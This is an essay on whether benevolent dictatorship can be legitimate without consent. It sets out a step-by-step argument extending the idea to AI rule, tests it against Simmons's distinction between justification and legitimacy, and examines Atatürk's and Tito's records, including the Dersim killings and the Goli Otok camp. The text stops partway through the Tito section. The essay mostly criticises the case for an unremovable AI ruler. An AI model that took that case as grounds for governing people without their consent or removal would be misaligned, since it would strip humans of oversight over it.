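# Benevolent Dictatorship and AI Rule: Judging Whether Unaccountable Power for the Public Good Can Be Legitimate Without Consent

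## The claim to be judged, and the terms needed to judge it

In a benevolent dictatorship, a ruler holds absolute power and people believe he uses it for the good of the whole population. Power is absolute when no court, parliament, election or rival can check or end it. Writers have applied the term to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, president of Turkey from 1923 to 1938, Josip Broz Tito, president of communist Yugoslavia from 1953 to 1980, and Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Admirers of these men often also claim that a ruler whom nobody can remove may still have a right to rule if he means well and his country prospers. People now make the same claim for artificial intelligence, arguing that an AI could rightly govern if it cared for human welfare and knew more than any cabinet.

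Conversable Economist's *Singapore Snapshots and Lee Kuan Yew* (2015), a blog post on Lee's economic record, traces the idea of benevolent dictatorship at least to Plato's philosopher-kings. The word "dictator" comes from the Roman Republic, where it meant a magistrate who held sole power in an emergency and for a limited time. Sulla took the office without the time limit, though he resigned after about a year, and Julius Caesar took it in perpetuity. Even so, Garibaldi could openly call himself dictator in Sicily in 1860. The word became an insult only later, and "benevolent" is meant to cancel that negative sense.

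### A label that reports an opinion

The definition depends on how people see the ruler, so publicity could make a cruel ruler count as benevolent or keep a kind one from counting. It therefore matters who judges the ruler and what information they have.

The Encyclopedia.com entry *Ghazi Mustapha Kemal Atatürk* credits "his benevolent dictatorship" with lasting reforms and describes him as a paternalistic ruler who was sure he knew the nation's needs. His confidence doesn't show whether the nation agreed.

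The judgement that Tito was benevolent comes from popular memory. The World (2015), a news outlet, reported that many people in the former Yugoslavia "remember the benevolent dictator affectionately". He had died thirty-five years earlier, and much of the affection may be due to the wars that followed in the 1990s. The historian Predrag Marković, quoted in The Independent, thought Yugoslavs had liked their lives under a "very soft or liberal dictatorship", but he also called Tito one of the greatest magicians of self-promotion. Both remarks can be true, so it is hard to tell how much of Tito's reputation comes from how he ruled and how much from how he promoted himself.

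Assessments of Lee come mostly from columnists and bloggers. "Benevolent dictatorship never looked so good," wrote Miller (2012) in *What Singapore can teach us*, a Washington Post column, though he was praising decades of one-party rule and did not apply the phrase to Lee by name. Tan (2015), in *A "Magnanimous Dictator" in Singapore*, thought that no magnanimous dictator in history deserved the title more than Lee. Conversable Economist rates Lee about as close to a benevolent dictator as modern times can offer, because his repression was mild for a dictator, he began to step back from formal control in the early 1990s, and he did not amass a vast fortune. The post leaves the final verdict to the people of Singapore.

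The word "dictator" is as disputed as the word "benevolent". Atatürk hated being called a dictator, according to his biographer Andrew Mango, who thought the word inappropriate. Middle East Quarterly's *Atatürk*, a review of the biography, reproduces a passage in which Mango likens him to a latter-day king who had delegated government. Project Syndicate's *The Real Singapore Model* similarly rejects the description of Lee's system as a one-party dictatorship on top of a free market, and credits him with using democratic institutions and the rule of law to restrain his own elite.

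In December 1946 George Orwell wrote to the American critic Dwight Macdonald that "there is no such thing as a benevolent dictat[or]ship", in a letter that The New York Review of Books excerpted in 2013. The sentence, which circulates on its own, comes from his answer to a question about *Animal Farm*. Macdonald had told him that some readers took the book to mean that revolutions always end badly for the underdog. Orwell replied that he meant that a conspiratorial revolution under power-hungry leaders only changes the masters, and that a revolution improves things radically only when the masses know how to "chuck out their leaders" once the job is done. He explained that the story's turning point was when the pigs kept the milk and apples for themselves and the other animals let them. His complaint is mainly that people cannot remove a dictator, and he thinks the dictator's good will does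 not make up for this. He does not argue that no dictator ever means well.

Neither the label nor the denial should be true by definition. Conversable Economist observes that the case for benevolent dictatorship is in a way irrefutable, because a defender can explain any failure by saying that the dictator was not benevolent enough. Orwell's sentence has the same defect if it is treated as a definition, because no amount of good government could then count against it. Anyone who wants to learn from the three leaders has to decide beforehand what would count as benevolence and as failure.

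### Four claims inside the phrase

Calling someone a benevolent dictator means that he held absolute power and had good intentions. Listeners usually also infer that the results were good and that he had a right to rule. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A ruler's intentions don't determine the results of his rule. A sincere ruler can starve a country by misunderstanding farming, while a selfish one can make it richer. The economist Mancur Olson compared such a selfish ruler to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle because he lives off them. Good intentions also don't settle whether a particular act was permissible. In 2010 remarks that Conversable Economist repeats, Lee said that not everything he did was right but that "everything I did was for an honorable purpose", and he mentioned "locking fellows up without trial". His purpose may well have been honourable, but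 that doesn't show he was entitled to lock them up.

Admiring portraits of a ruler show most clearly how people can move from his character to his results, and from his results to a right to rule. In *The Honest Authoritarian*, a 2026 essay, the inventor and engineer Hillis recounts that Lee lived in the same plain bungalow for decades, that he made ministries write reports on their own failures, and that the system he built has outlasted him. The essay also records that he suppressed press freedom and jailed critics for holding even small demonstrations. Hillis never states that the honesty and the growth gave Lee a right to do this, but a reader could finish the essay believing it. *The Lee Kuan Yew Conundrum*, an article in The Atlantic, notes that Lee governed undemocratically but effectively, and raises the question of what the ultimate purpose of government is. If the answer is "good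 results", then effectiveness starts to look like a right to rule. Whether it is one depends on a distinction that ordinary political talk tends to blur.

### Being worth having and having a right to rule

The philosopher A. John Simmons drew that distinction most sharply in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). He argued that we can ask two different questions about a state, and that a good answer to one does not settle the other. He illustrated the point with a business, and we can use a firm that clears snow as an example.

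Suppose the firm clears every drive on a street. It works carefully and charges little, and the residents are better off with it than without it. These facts offer a justification, which shows that an arrangement is better than its alternatives, or at least that it does no wrong. Simmons describes justification as defensive, because people ask for one when they have an objection in mind, and it succeeds by meeting that objection.

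If the firm bills a householder who never hired it, its efficiency does not entitle it to payment. Simmons points out that a business can be excellent without having any right to have you as a client. Legitimacy is the political version of that right. He defines it as a state's moral right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. Authority here means the part of this right that is exercised by giving instructions. If the firm tells a client to move her car by seven, she has a duty to move it because she agreed to the terms. The neighbour who never signed up may have good reason to move his car too, but the firm's order gives him no duty to do so.

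Suppose finally that everyone on the street believes they owe the money, perhaps because the firm has been telling them so for years. This belief, called perceived legitimacy, keeps the payments coming in but creates no debt. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, use "legitimacy" for this kind of belief, which is a sensible thing to measure when explaining why people obey. Simmons objects to treating it as the right to rule itself. If belief were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination, and people have often come to feel obliged to rulers whose power rested only on irresistible force. A state may also have the right to rule while its subjects withhold support because they have been deceived or through their own failings. Crowds at a leader's grave, however sincere, therefore cannot settle whether the leader had a right to rule.

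Simmons denies that providing a benefit nobody asked for gives the provider a right to command, even when the provider is a government that keeps people alive rather than a firm that clears snow. He accepts that states do things no business can, such as suppressing violence and enforcing rights, but we do not think that a person who helps another unasked gains a right to command them. In the version of the view he prefers, a justified state gives everyone a reason not to undermine it and usually a reason to support it. Those reasons apply to any good state anywhere, so they cannot explain why a person owes obedience to one ruler in particular. Simmons, following John Locke, thinks only an interaction between ruler and subject can explain that. The standard case is consent, meaning agreement to be ruled, which may be express, tacit or hypothetical, though Simmons reads Locke as requiring actual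 consent. A ruler can therefore be legitimate for some subjects and not for others.

Simmons presents Immanuel Kant as the main rival to this separation. Kant held that nobody's rights are secure outside a state and that everyone therefore has a duty to live under one, so the argument that justifies the state also gives it the right to rule. Simmons objects that a duty to join some state does not explain a duty to obey the laws of the particular state one lives in. An argument for having a state also does not, by itself, justify letting one man run it with no means of removing him. Simmons allows that a legitimate state can have an illegitimate government, for instance one that took power by force. Still, on a view like Kant's, showing that a rule is worth having goes further toward showing that the ruler has a right to rule than Locke's followers think, and this makes the case for benevolent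 dictatorship stronger.

The same confusion appears in writing about machines. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) examined automated decision systems, which are programs that make or help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or detain before trial. They found that researchers in that field often mistake legitimacy for public acceptance, fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. One of their cases is COMPAS, software that scores defendants for American judges. Its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over detention that had belonged to the state, and better predictions would not show that the company ought to have it. They also give reasons to be especially wary of public approval of these systems: people stop questioning systems they use every day, computation looks objective, and companies keep the workings secret. Stone and Mittelstadt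 discuss the power of the people who design and use such systems. With an AI ruler, meaning an AI that makes binding decisions for people who cannot overrule or remove it, the question would be whether the machine's own power is legitimate.

### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the case for extending benevolent dictatorship to AI runs as follows.

1. Atatürk, Tito and Lee held unaccountable power: nobody could demand reasons from them and impose consequences, including removal.
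2. They meant to use that power for the good of their people.
3. Their countries did well because of them.
4. Their good intentions and good results made their rule legitimate without consent.
5. An AI would mean at least as well as they did, and would know more.
6. So the rule of an AI could be legitimate too, without consent.

Steps 1 to 3 are historical claims. The word "because" makes step 3 harder to establish, since it depends on a counterfactual claim about what would have happened under a different ruler or system. Step 4 is a moral claim, often called performance legitimacy, and growth figures alone cannot establish it. If Simmons is right, the first three steps provide at most a justification. Another objection is that people are wronged just by living under someone's uncontrolled power, which philosophers call domination. This objection would apply even if the results were perfect.

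Step 5 combines two predictions, either of which could come true without the other. The first, that an AI would mean well, is about alignment, the work of making an AI reliably pursue the aims intended for it. The second, that it would know more, is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Courts that consult COMPAS have given software a small share in a decision. A handover, the deliberate transfer of governing power from humans to AI, would go much further.

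The link between steps 1 and 4 is also weak. If Lee's defenders are right that he was no dictator and ruled through elections and law, his claim to have ruled rightly is stronger, but he is no longer an example of unaccountable power and his record can't be used to justify an AI ruler. The freer his people were to remove a leader, the less his example supports the conclusion.

However, someone could concede that all three statesmen were harmful or merely lucky and still defend the conclusion, on the grounds that a ruler who really was wise and good would have a right to rule, and that an AI might be the first one available. That version of the argument depends entirely on steps 4 and 5, and the three leaders only illustrate how people have tended to use such power.

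They can show even that only if we ask the same questions about each one. Otherwise, admirers and critics will each pick the evidence that suits them, such as the railways built or the people imprisoned.

1. How did he get power, and how did he keep it? The answer shows whether anyone could have stopped him, whatever the constitution promised.
2. What did he aim at? His speeches are weak evidence. His conduct when the public good cost him something is better.
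3. What resulted? This covers the whole record, including what got worse.
4. Whom did his rule harm? National averages can rise while a minority or an opposition pays for it, and those people's claim against the ruler does not shrink because others gained.
5. What happened after him? Successors inherit the power without necessarily inheriting the good will, and a result that needed one man to hold it up may not last long without him.

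## Atatürk's rule in Turkey: powers, results and costs

Mustafa Kemal was an Ottoman general who led the resistance when the victors of the First World War tried to partition Anatolia. By the end of 1922 his army had won and the national assembly in Ankara had abolished the sultanate. On 29 October 1923 the assembly proclaimed a republic and made him its president, an office he held until he died on 10 November 1938. The assembly gave him the surname Atatürk, usually translated as "father of the Turks", in 1934.

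### How he got power and kept it

Parliament could still defeat Atatürk at first, and in October 1923 it chose two men for senior posts over the government's candidates. The historian Erik-Jan Zürcher describes in *Turkey* how Atatürk turned this defeat to his advantage. He persuaded the cabinet to treat the vote as a motion of no confidence and resign, and told his leading followers to refuse posts in a new one. When the assembly could not form a government and asked his advice, he proposed a republic whose president would appoint the prime minister. Several heroes of the independence war, who were away from the capital at the time, complained that calling a state a republic did not make it free.

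Many people in Istanbul saw the caliph, the religious head of Sunni Muslims and a member of the Ottoman dynasty, as the only possible counterweight to Atatürk. In March 1924 the assembly abolished the caliphate and expelled the dynasty. That November, 32 deputies left the ruling party (soon renamed the Republican People's Party) and founded the Progressive Republican Party. The new party was also secular and nationalist, but it wanted decentralisation, a separation of powers and slower reform.

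It lasted less than seven months. In February 1925 a Kurdish revolt under Sheikh Said, a religious leader, broke out in the south-east, and hardliners in the ruling party demanded stronger measures than the prime minister, Fethi Okyar, would take. Atatürk sided with them, and Fethi lost office. His successor, İsmet İnönü, at once had the assembly pass the Law on the Maintenance of Order, which let the government ban any organisation or publication that it thought might disturb order. The law applied to the whole country, not just the area of the revolt. The assembly also revived the Independence Tribunals, special courts whose judges were members of parliament and whose verdicts could not be appealed.

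The government then closed eight of Istanbul's main newspapers and periodicals, and in June it closed the Progressive party. A tribunal had found that party members supported the revolt, although the party's chairman, Kâzım Karabekir, had emphatically backed the government's policy in the east. The law was to last two years but stayed in force until 1929. Ozoglu judges in *Opposition in Ankara* that the law "virtually eliminated any and all future opposition" to Atatürk and his inner circle.

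In June 1926 the authorities uncovered a plot to assassinate Atatürk in İzmir. A tribunal condemned sixteen men to death, though the prosecution had not proved that most of them took part, and four more were hanged after a second trial in Ankara. Karabekir and three other generals went free because the public objected and the army showed signs of discontent, so Atatürk's power still had limits, at least over famous soldiers.

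Ordinary citizens had no such protection. The 1924 constitution gave all power to the assembly, but three party leaders drew up the list of candidates, and deputies had to vote as the party had decided in closed session. Zürcher calls the system a dictatorship, while the biographer Mango describes Atatürk as a king who delegated. The two descriptions are compatible because İsmet ran the country from day to day, but Atatürk decided whether he kept that role.

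Atatürk tried an opposition party once more in 1930, when the world depression was hurting farmers. He asked his old friend Fethi to found the Free Republican Party, to give discontent an outlet and make his own lethargic party more active. Zürcher thinks he may also have wanted to put pressure on İsmet, who had built a following. Fethi asked him to promise neutrality, and Atatürk had his own sister join the new party as a sign of good faith.

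The party was far more popular than its sponsor had expected. Huge crowds met Fethi in İzmir, where the police fired on people and killed a boy. In October the party won 30 of 502 local councils. Fethi accused the ruling party of large-scale fraud, and its supporters accused him of treason. Atatürk told him privately that he could no longer stay neutral. Fethi would not campaign against Atatürk, so he closed the party in November, about three months after founding it.

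### The reforms, and what they suggest about his aims

With the opposition gone, Atatürk changed Turkish life quickly. In 1925 the government closed the dervish lodges and religious shrines and banned the fez. In 1926 the assembly adopted the Swiss civil code, which banned polygamy and put marriage under civil law. Earlier Ottoman reformers had secularised much of the law and the schools but left family law mostly unchanged.

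In November 1928 the assembly replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet. The new letters fitted Turkish vowels much better and made reading easier to learn. They also cut later generations off from almost everything their grandparents had written.

Women gained the right to vote in local elections in 1930 and to vote and stand in national elections in December 1934, ten years before women in France. Eighteen women entered the assembly the following March. Zürcher counts this as an important step even though the elections were a formality. The reform gave women equal standing in law, but neither women nor men could vote the government out. Five months after the reform, the Turkish Women's Union dissolved itself at the ruling party's request, on the grounds that it had achieved its aims.

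Some of these measures were very unpopular. People defended the shrines, which were part of everyday worship, and many saw the brimmed hat as a Christian symbol. A ruler who only wanted to stay in power would have left both alone, so the reforms are good evidence that Atatürk believed in them. The events of 1930 are evidence of how he treated political freedom, which he gave up when it threatened his party's hold on power.

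Zürcher explains the pattern by the reformers' priorities. The Young Turks, the generation of officers and officials to which Atatürk belonged, wanted above all to strengthen and preserve the state, and they treated democracy as a means to that end. Karpat (2016), in *Turkey's Politics*, likewise describes reformers who thought society had to change its customs and institutions completely to survive and stay independent. Someone who believes this can sincerely want the public good and still see an opposition party as a danger to it.

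### Income, literacy and village life

The best economic figures come from *Economic change in twentieth-century Turkey*, by the economic historian Şevket Pamuk. Incomes are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| | 1913 | 1923 | 1935 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $1,200 | $710 | – | $1,620 |
| Share of the level in Western Europe and the US | 29% | 16% | – | 24% |
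| Adults able to read | about 10% | 10% at most | 19% | 28% or 32% |
| Life expectancy | about 30 | – | about 30 | 47 |

(Pamuk gives both literacy figures for 1950, and the life expectancy under 1935 is for the 1930s generally.)

Atatürk's economic record looks much better measured from 1923 than from 1913. Income per head grew by 3.1% a year from 1923 to 1950, which is impressive for a period that included a depression and a world war, but by only 0.8% a year from 1913 to 1950. Ten years of war, deportation and flight had cut the population by a fifth and income per head by about 40% by the time the republic began, so much of its early growth was recovery.

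*Intervention during the Great Depression*, an earlier study by Pamuk, estimates that income per head rose by 8.4% a year from 1923 to 1929 and by 3.0% a year from 1929 to 1939. Applied to his figure for 1923, those rates give roughly $1,150 in 1929, just short of the pre-war level, and about $1,550 in 1939. Income per head would then have been a little under a third higher in 1939, the year after Atatürk's death, than before the First World War. These figures don't show whether another government would have done as well.

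Literacy about doubled between the 1920s and 1935, but in 1935 only 8% of women could read, compared with 31% of men. In 1950, only 13% of women could. Pamuk finds that through the twentieth century Turkey had less schooling than developing countries with similar incomes, and in *Uneven centuries* (2019) lists this among the reasons why incomes did not grow faster over two centuries.

In 1933 the government reorganised Istanbul's university and dismissed two-thirds of the teaching staff, keeping its most dependable supporters. That year it also invited 63 German professors, many of whom needed refuge from Hitler. Zürcher credits them with raising academic standards dramatically.

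Most Turks were peasants, and the country's modernization reached them less. The government eased their burden in 1924 by abolishing the tithe, a hated tax on harvests. But as late as 1953, only ten of Turkey's 40,000 villages were connected to the electricity grid. Villagers knew the modern state mainly through gendarmes and tax collectors, and the government had closed the shrines where they prayed.

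### The people who paid for it

Zürcher counts nearly 7,500 people arrested and 660 executed under the Law on the Maintenance of Order. More executions followed in other emergencies. In December 1930 a group of dervishes in the town of Menemen called for the return of the caliphate and beheaded a young officer while over a thousand bystanders watched without protest. The state executed 28 people. Atatürk at first supported a bill to raze the town and deport everyone in it, but neither happened.

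Kurds, about a fifth of the population, suffered most. During the independence war, Atatürk and other leaders promised them autonomy. Afterwards the republic banned teaching Kurdish or using it in public, and forcibly moved influential landowners and chiefs to the west. The leaders of the 1925 Kurdish revolt wanted an autonomous or independent Kurdistan, while most of their followers wanted to restore the caliphate and holy law.

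The army put down the revolt within about three months. A tribunal hanged Sheikh Said and dozens of others, and the government deported more than 20,000 Kurds. No reliable count of the dead exists. Kurdish nationalist writers soon claimed about 15,000, but there is little other evidence for that figure, and Zürcher gives no total. In July 1930, during a later revolt near Mount Ararat, soldiers killed thousands more in the Zilan valley. Press reports at the time put the dead there at anywhere from 4,500 women and old people to 15,000 "rebels".

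The worst killing took place in Dersim, a mountainous district of Alevi Kurds, who belong to a heterodox branch of Islam. Alevi Kurds had fought against Sheikh Said's men in 1925, and Alevis generally supported the secular republic. In December 1935 the assembly passed a special law that put Dersim, renamed Tunceli, under a military governor who could exile its inhabitants and confirm death sentences. Atatürk told the assembly in 1936 that Dersim was the country's most important internal problem. The attacks on a bridge and a police convoy that the government called a rebellion came more than a year after the law was passed.

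In May 1937 the cabinet ordered an offensive to destroy villages and move families out. Aircraft bombed the district, and in November the state hanged seven men, including the tribal leader Seyid Riza. The following summer the army returned in greater force, and soldiers rounded up and killed civilians, many of them women and children. Ruhr University Bochum's *Historical Background* compares two official figures from that year, 7,954 people killed or arrested and 1,019 weapons seized, and concludes that most of the victims were unarmed.

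Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of five or more. An official report recorded 13,160 civilians killed in 1938, and in 2011 the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, apologised for the deaths of 13,806 people, a figure from state documents. A British estimate from the time was 40,000, which the historian Hans-Lukas Kieser considers implausibly high. The anthropologist Dilşa Deniz puts the toll between 46,000 and 63,000, and the historian Annika Törne between 32,000 and 70,000. Even the lowest figure, from the official report, is about twenty times the number of people executed under the 1925 law.

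Scholars also disagree about what to call the state's campaign in Dersim. Martin van Bruinessen, an anthropologist who studies the Kurds, describes it in *Dersim rebellion* as one of the blackest pages in the republic's history, and cites a British consul who compared it with the Armenian massacres of 1915. He thinks the state meant to resettle and subdue the people of Dersim rather than exterminate them, so he calls it ethnocide, the destruction of a language and an identity, rather than genocide. Deniz, Törne and the historian Bülent Bilmez call it genocide, and Bilmez also denies that there was any organised rebellion to put down.

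Atatürk's personal responsibility for the campaign is hard to determine. Osman Pamukoğlu, a retired general, said that Atatürk ordered the operation, and Celâl Bayar, prime minister in 1938, reportedly said much the same. But Atatürk was dying by the summer of 1938 and may have known little of the final sweep. It is clearer why nobody stopped the campaign. The press celebrated it, and the assembly had no opposition to ask how many people had died.

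### Did he prepare Turkey for democracy?

Atatürk's defenders answer much of this by saying he was a tutor who held power for a time so that Turks could later govern themselves. In 1923 the country was ruined and nine in ten adults could not read. Free elections might well have brought back the caliphate, and were unlikely to have given women the vote. He kept a parliament, a constitution and regular elections, even when they were hollow, and twice let an opposition party exist. Twelve years after his death, his party lost an election and gave up power peacefully, which few ruling parties of that kind have done. His defenders can also point out that many teachers, doctors and officials worked hard for his vision. Zürcher himself complains that revisionist historians overlook them.

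The weak point in this argument is that Atatürk's government closed the Progressive Republican Party. Turkish politics was fairly open before March 1925, and the party was secular and led by men with as good a record in the independence war as almost anyone. If they were unfit to compete for power, it is hard to see who would have been fit. A tutor should also give pupils more freedom as they learn, but after 1930 the government tightened its control. In 1931 it closed the Turkish Hearths, a nationalist cultural movement with more than 30,000 members that broadly shared the government's ideas, and took the power to shut any newspaper that contradicted the country's "general policies". The same year, the ruling party officially declared Turkey a one-party state.

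The political opening came under İsmet İnönü, Atatürk's successor as president, and it had other causes. İnönü had inherited Atatürk's power and used it in 1942 to impose a wealth tax that fell mainly on non-Muslims. By 1945 inflation, price controls and land reform had turned officials, merchants and landowners against him, and the peasants had never been won over. The Soviet Union was demanding territory, and İnönü wanted American support. He allowed an opposition as a safety valve for discontent. Zürcher says he had in mind Atatürk's 1930 experiment with a controlled opposition, so that precedent had some influence.

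Four deputies from the ruling party, among them Bayar and the landowner Adnan Menderes, founded the Democrat Party in January 1946. The government brought the next election forward by a year to catch the new party unprepared. There was no secret ballot or impartial supervision, and officials destroyed the ballots after announcing the result. The Democrats got 62 of 465 seats after what Zürcher calls massive vote rigging. The rigging is evidence against the claim that the regime was preparing the electorate for self-government.

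In 1950 the votes were counted, and the Democrats won. Menderes became prime minister, Bayar became president, and İnönü went into opposition. This is the best evidence for reading one-party rule as tutelage for democracy, and it deserves weight. İnönü could have suppressed the Democrats as his party had suppressed its rivals in 1925 and 1930, but he chose not to, partly because he trusted Bayar to keep the state secular. The Democratic leaders who first removed Atatürk's party from power had been trained in it, and Bayar had been prime minister during the killing in Dersim.

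The army was less willing to let voters decide. In 1960 officers overthrew the Democrats, who had begun to restrict the opposition, and the following year they hanged Menderes. The constitution of 1961 was more liberal than the old one but gave the army a legal role in politics. Commanders forced out another government in 1971. In 1980 they took power again and suppressed every party and trade union. They presented themselves as guardians of Atatürk's republic, and the constitution they introduced in 1982 commits the state to his principles.

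It is debatable how far this counts against Atatürk. In 1924 he had made officers choose between their commands and their seats in parliament, so the generals were hardly following his example. Ahmad, in *The Making of Modern Turkey*, warns against treating the army as monolithic and unchanging, and the coups of 1960 and 1980 did lead to very different constitutions. Still, the officers shared his central assumption that people who understood what the republic needed could overrule those who did not. That assumption sets no end to the tutelage, because the people in charge also decide when the public is ready to govern itself.

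The tutelage argument can still support a more modest claim, that Atatürk left behind a parliament and a habit of holding elections, which a successor under pressure could turn into real democratic institutions. Many dictators leave less. But this doesn't show that he planned the outcome, or explain why preparing Turkey for democracy required the violence in Dersim.

Turks cannot debate Atatürk's rule entirely freely. In 1951, under the Democrats, parliament passed Law 5816, which punishes publicly insulting his memory with one to three years in prison and damaging his statues or tomb with up to five. The law makes it harder to tell how much of the public affection for him is real, though much of it surely is.

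## Tito's rule in Yugoslavia: powers, results and what followed his death

Josip Broz Tito was a metalworker from Croatia who led Yugoslavia's small, illegal Communist Party from the late 1930s. After Germany and its allies invaded and divided the country in April 1941, he built the resistance army known as the Partisans. He ruled Yugoslavia, a federation of six republics, from 1945 until he died on 4 May 1980. Eleven years later the federation broke up in a series of wars, so much of the argument about Tito concerns what he left behind.

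### From Partisan commander to president for life

The Partisans fought the occupiers while also fighting a civil war, mainly against the Ustasha (fascists who ran a German-backed Croatian state) and the Chetniks (Serb royalists). By 1945 the Partisans controlled the country with their own army. Uvalić (2018), in *The rise and fall of market socialism in Yugoslavia*, contrasts this with most of Eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union imposed communist rule, and thinks this difference explains the regime's wide popular support. Kukić (2017), in *Socialist Growth Revisited*, agrees that the support was genuine, but only "to an extent".

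In May 1945, as the Partisans took power, Croatian and Slovene troops who had fought on the German side fled to Austria with many civilians. British forces there turned them back or handed them over to the Partisans, who killed tens of thousands of them without a proper trial, many in the forests of Slovenia. Demographers reject émigré writers' claims of hundreds of thousands of dead. Tito's own part is unclear. In mid-May he sent a telegram forbidding the killing of prisoners, but later that month he told a crowd in Ljubljana that justice had already reached most of these enemies. His government kept silent about the graves for the rest of his life.

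Under pressure from the Allies, Tito had taken a few royalist politicians into his government. They resigned before the election of November 1945 and called for a boycott, complaining that the communists were harassing their supporters and press. The communist-led People's Front ran the only list. Each voter dropped a rubber ball into either the Front's box or a box for rejecting its list, and the Front won about 90% of the vote. Tito might well have won a free election, but because this one wasn't free, the result doesn't measure how many people wanted him.

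Tito was prime minister until 1963 and president from 1953, and he led the party and commanded the armed forces throughout. The 1963 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms but exempted him. In 1974 a new constitution allowed the assembly to elect him for an unlimited term, which it did, and nobody else ever held the office.

### The break with Stalin and the camp on Goli Otok

At first Tito's party copied the Soviet Union in almost everything. It also tried to spread communism in the Balkans on its own, and Stalin objected. On 28 June 1948 the Cominform, the Soviet-controlled association of communist parties, publicly condemned the Yugoslav leadership in the hope of bringing it down. Tito refused to give way, though the Soviet bloc cut off trade and there were signs that it might invade.

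Tito's defiance in 1948 kept Yugoslavia independent. It also served his own interests, because he would probably have lost his job and perhaps his life if he had given in. It is therefore weaker evidence that he put the country first than his admirers claim.

The break confused many party members, who had spent three years praising Stalin as the party required. Some remained loyal to him. The secret police began to arrest real and suspected supporters of the Soviet side, and in July 1949 opened a camp on Goli Otok, an uninhabited Adriatic island without drinking water. In *Goli Otok*, a short history of the camp, Previšić, Stamenić and Bralić count 13,000 people who passed through it by 1956, of whom 287 died. They put the number registered in all the camps and prisons for Stalin's alleged supporters at 15,737. In *Who Were the People Sent to Goli Otok?*, Cvetković (2019) uses incomplete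 secret-police files and arrives at a total of at least 16,288. Some other estimates of the dead reach 400.

The police relied mainly on prisoners to break one another. New arrivals had to run between two lines of inmates, sometimes more than a thousand in all, who punched and kicked them. To show that they had reformed, prisoners had to denounce people who were still free and attack inmates who held out. The police rarely entered the camp and left privileged prisoners, who had beds and unlimited food, to run it. Prokić (2023), in *‘We build Barren Island, Barren Island builds us’*, describes how inmates quarried the island's limestone and built their own prison from it. Guards also made prisoners stand for hours to shade young trees from the sun.

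In *Tito's Gulag*, Previšić (2025) compares the campaign to Stalin's terror of the 1930s. The methods and choice of victims were similar, since many victims were party members punished for opinions that had recently been compulsory. The death toll was much lower in Yugoslavia. Stalin's police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, while about one in forty-five prisoners died on Goli Otok.

Tito's defenders reply that he faced a real threat from Moscow and that a Soviet takeover would have been far bloodier. That could justify watching or detaining people who were working for Stalin, but it doesn't explain why the police made prisoners beat each other, or why the camp stayed open until late 1956, more than three years after Stalin's death. Cvetković found that the terror was worst between 1949 and 1951 and then eased. But the police often rearrested former prisoners in times of tension,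 including 1968 and 1980, and pressed many into working as informers.

### How workers' self-management worked

The quarrel with Stalin also gave Yugoslav communists a reason to invent their own kind of socialism. They were already disappointed with central planning, because factories met their targets by producing shoddy goods and workers had no stake in how well their firm did.

A law of 2 July 1950 handed management of state firms to their workers. They elected a council of 15 to 120 members, except in firms with fewer than 30 workers, where everyone sat on it. The council chose a management board, at least three-quarters of whose members had to be production workers. The council also had a say in appointing and removing the manager. It decided what to produce and whom to hire and, within limits, what to charge and how to share out the income.

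The workers never owned the firm. From 1953 its assets were "social property", which belonged to society as a whole, and the constitution of 1974 declared that nobody owned them. The party still set the main goals of the economy and interfered in firms' decisions. Until the 1960s, central funds also controlled most investment. The reforms of 1965 gave the councils much more freedom to divide the firm's income between investment and workers' pay.

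Kukić argues that this freedom had a serious flaw, because it encouraged workers to maximise income per worker rather than the firm's total income. Suppose 100 workers share an income of 1,000, or 10 each. An extra worker would add 8, which benefits the country if that person would otherwise be unemployed. But 101 people would then share 1,008, so the existing workers would each earn slightly less and do better by keeping the newcomer out. New firms could have hired the people they kept out, but local governments decided whether anyone could start one, and the banks belonged to existing firms.

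*The boulevard of broken dreams?* (Spruk, Kovac and Garoupa, 2025) cites research suggesting that the party introduced self-management mainly to discipline workers, by making their councils responsible for holding down wages and deciding on layoffs. Jezernik, in *Goli otok kot zibelka socialističnega samoupravljanja*, calls the Goli Otok prison camp the cradle of self-management. The charge has some force, since the self-management law dates from the worst years of the terror. Still, Yugoslav workers could elect a council that could remove a manager, which workers in the Soviet Union and most Western companies could not do, though they had no similar way to remove Tito.

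### Travel, culture and the limits of criticism

Unlike most people under communist rule, Yugoslavs could also leave. In 1966, with unemployment rising, the government let anyone work abroad. By 1981 about a tenth of the labour force had moved to the West, mostly to West Germany, and the money they sent home became one of Yugoslavia's main sources of foreign currency.

Tito kept Yugoslavia out of both Cold War blocs. In 1961 he hosted the conference in Belgrade that launched the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly Asian and African states. Yugoslavia traded more with Western countries than with the Soviet bloc, and Western governments gave it aid and loans because they wanted it to stay independent of Moscow.

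Yugoslavs could watch Western films and buy rock records. From 1964 the Zagreb journal *Praxis* published Marxist philosophers who criticised the system, and film-makers mocked official optimism. The authorities decided how much criticism to allow, and in the 1970s they became stricter. They jailed the director Lazar Stojanović over his film *Plastic Jesus*, shut down *Praxis*, and removed eight philosophers from their posts at the University of Belgrade.

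Tito dealt with criticism from within the party more severely. Milovan Djilas, a vice-president and one of Tito's closest wartime comrades, published articles in late 1953 calling for more democracy and attacking the privileges of officials. The party stripped him of his posts in January 1954. He argued in *The New Class*, published abroad in 1957, that communist officials had become a new ruling class because they controlled and enjoyed the property that supposedly belonged to everyone. Tito, who had several villas and an island retreat, was an obvious example. Djilas spent about nine years in prison, partly for the book.

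### Growth, schooling, health and debt

Yugoslavs grew richer quickly for most of Tito's rule. Kukić notes that Yugoslavia had the fastest-growing socialist economy after the Second World War, and one of the fastest-growing in Europe in the 1950s and 1960s. Output per person of working age rose by about 6.5% a year from 1952 to 1960 and by a little over 4% a year in the next two decades. These rates include the trend growth of 1.1% a year that Kukić subtracts in his own figures. The share of workers employed in agriculture fell from 74% in 1952 to 19% in 1989.

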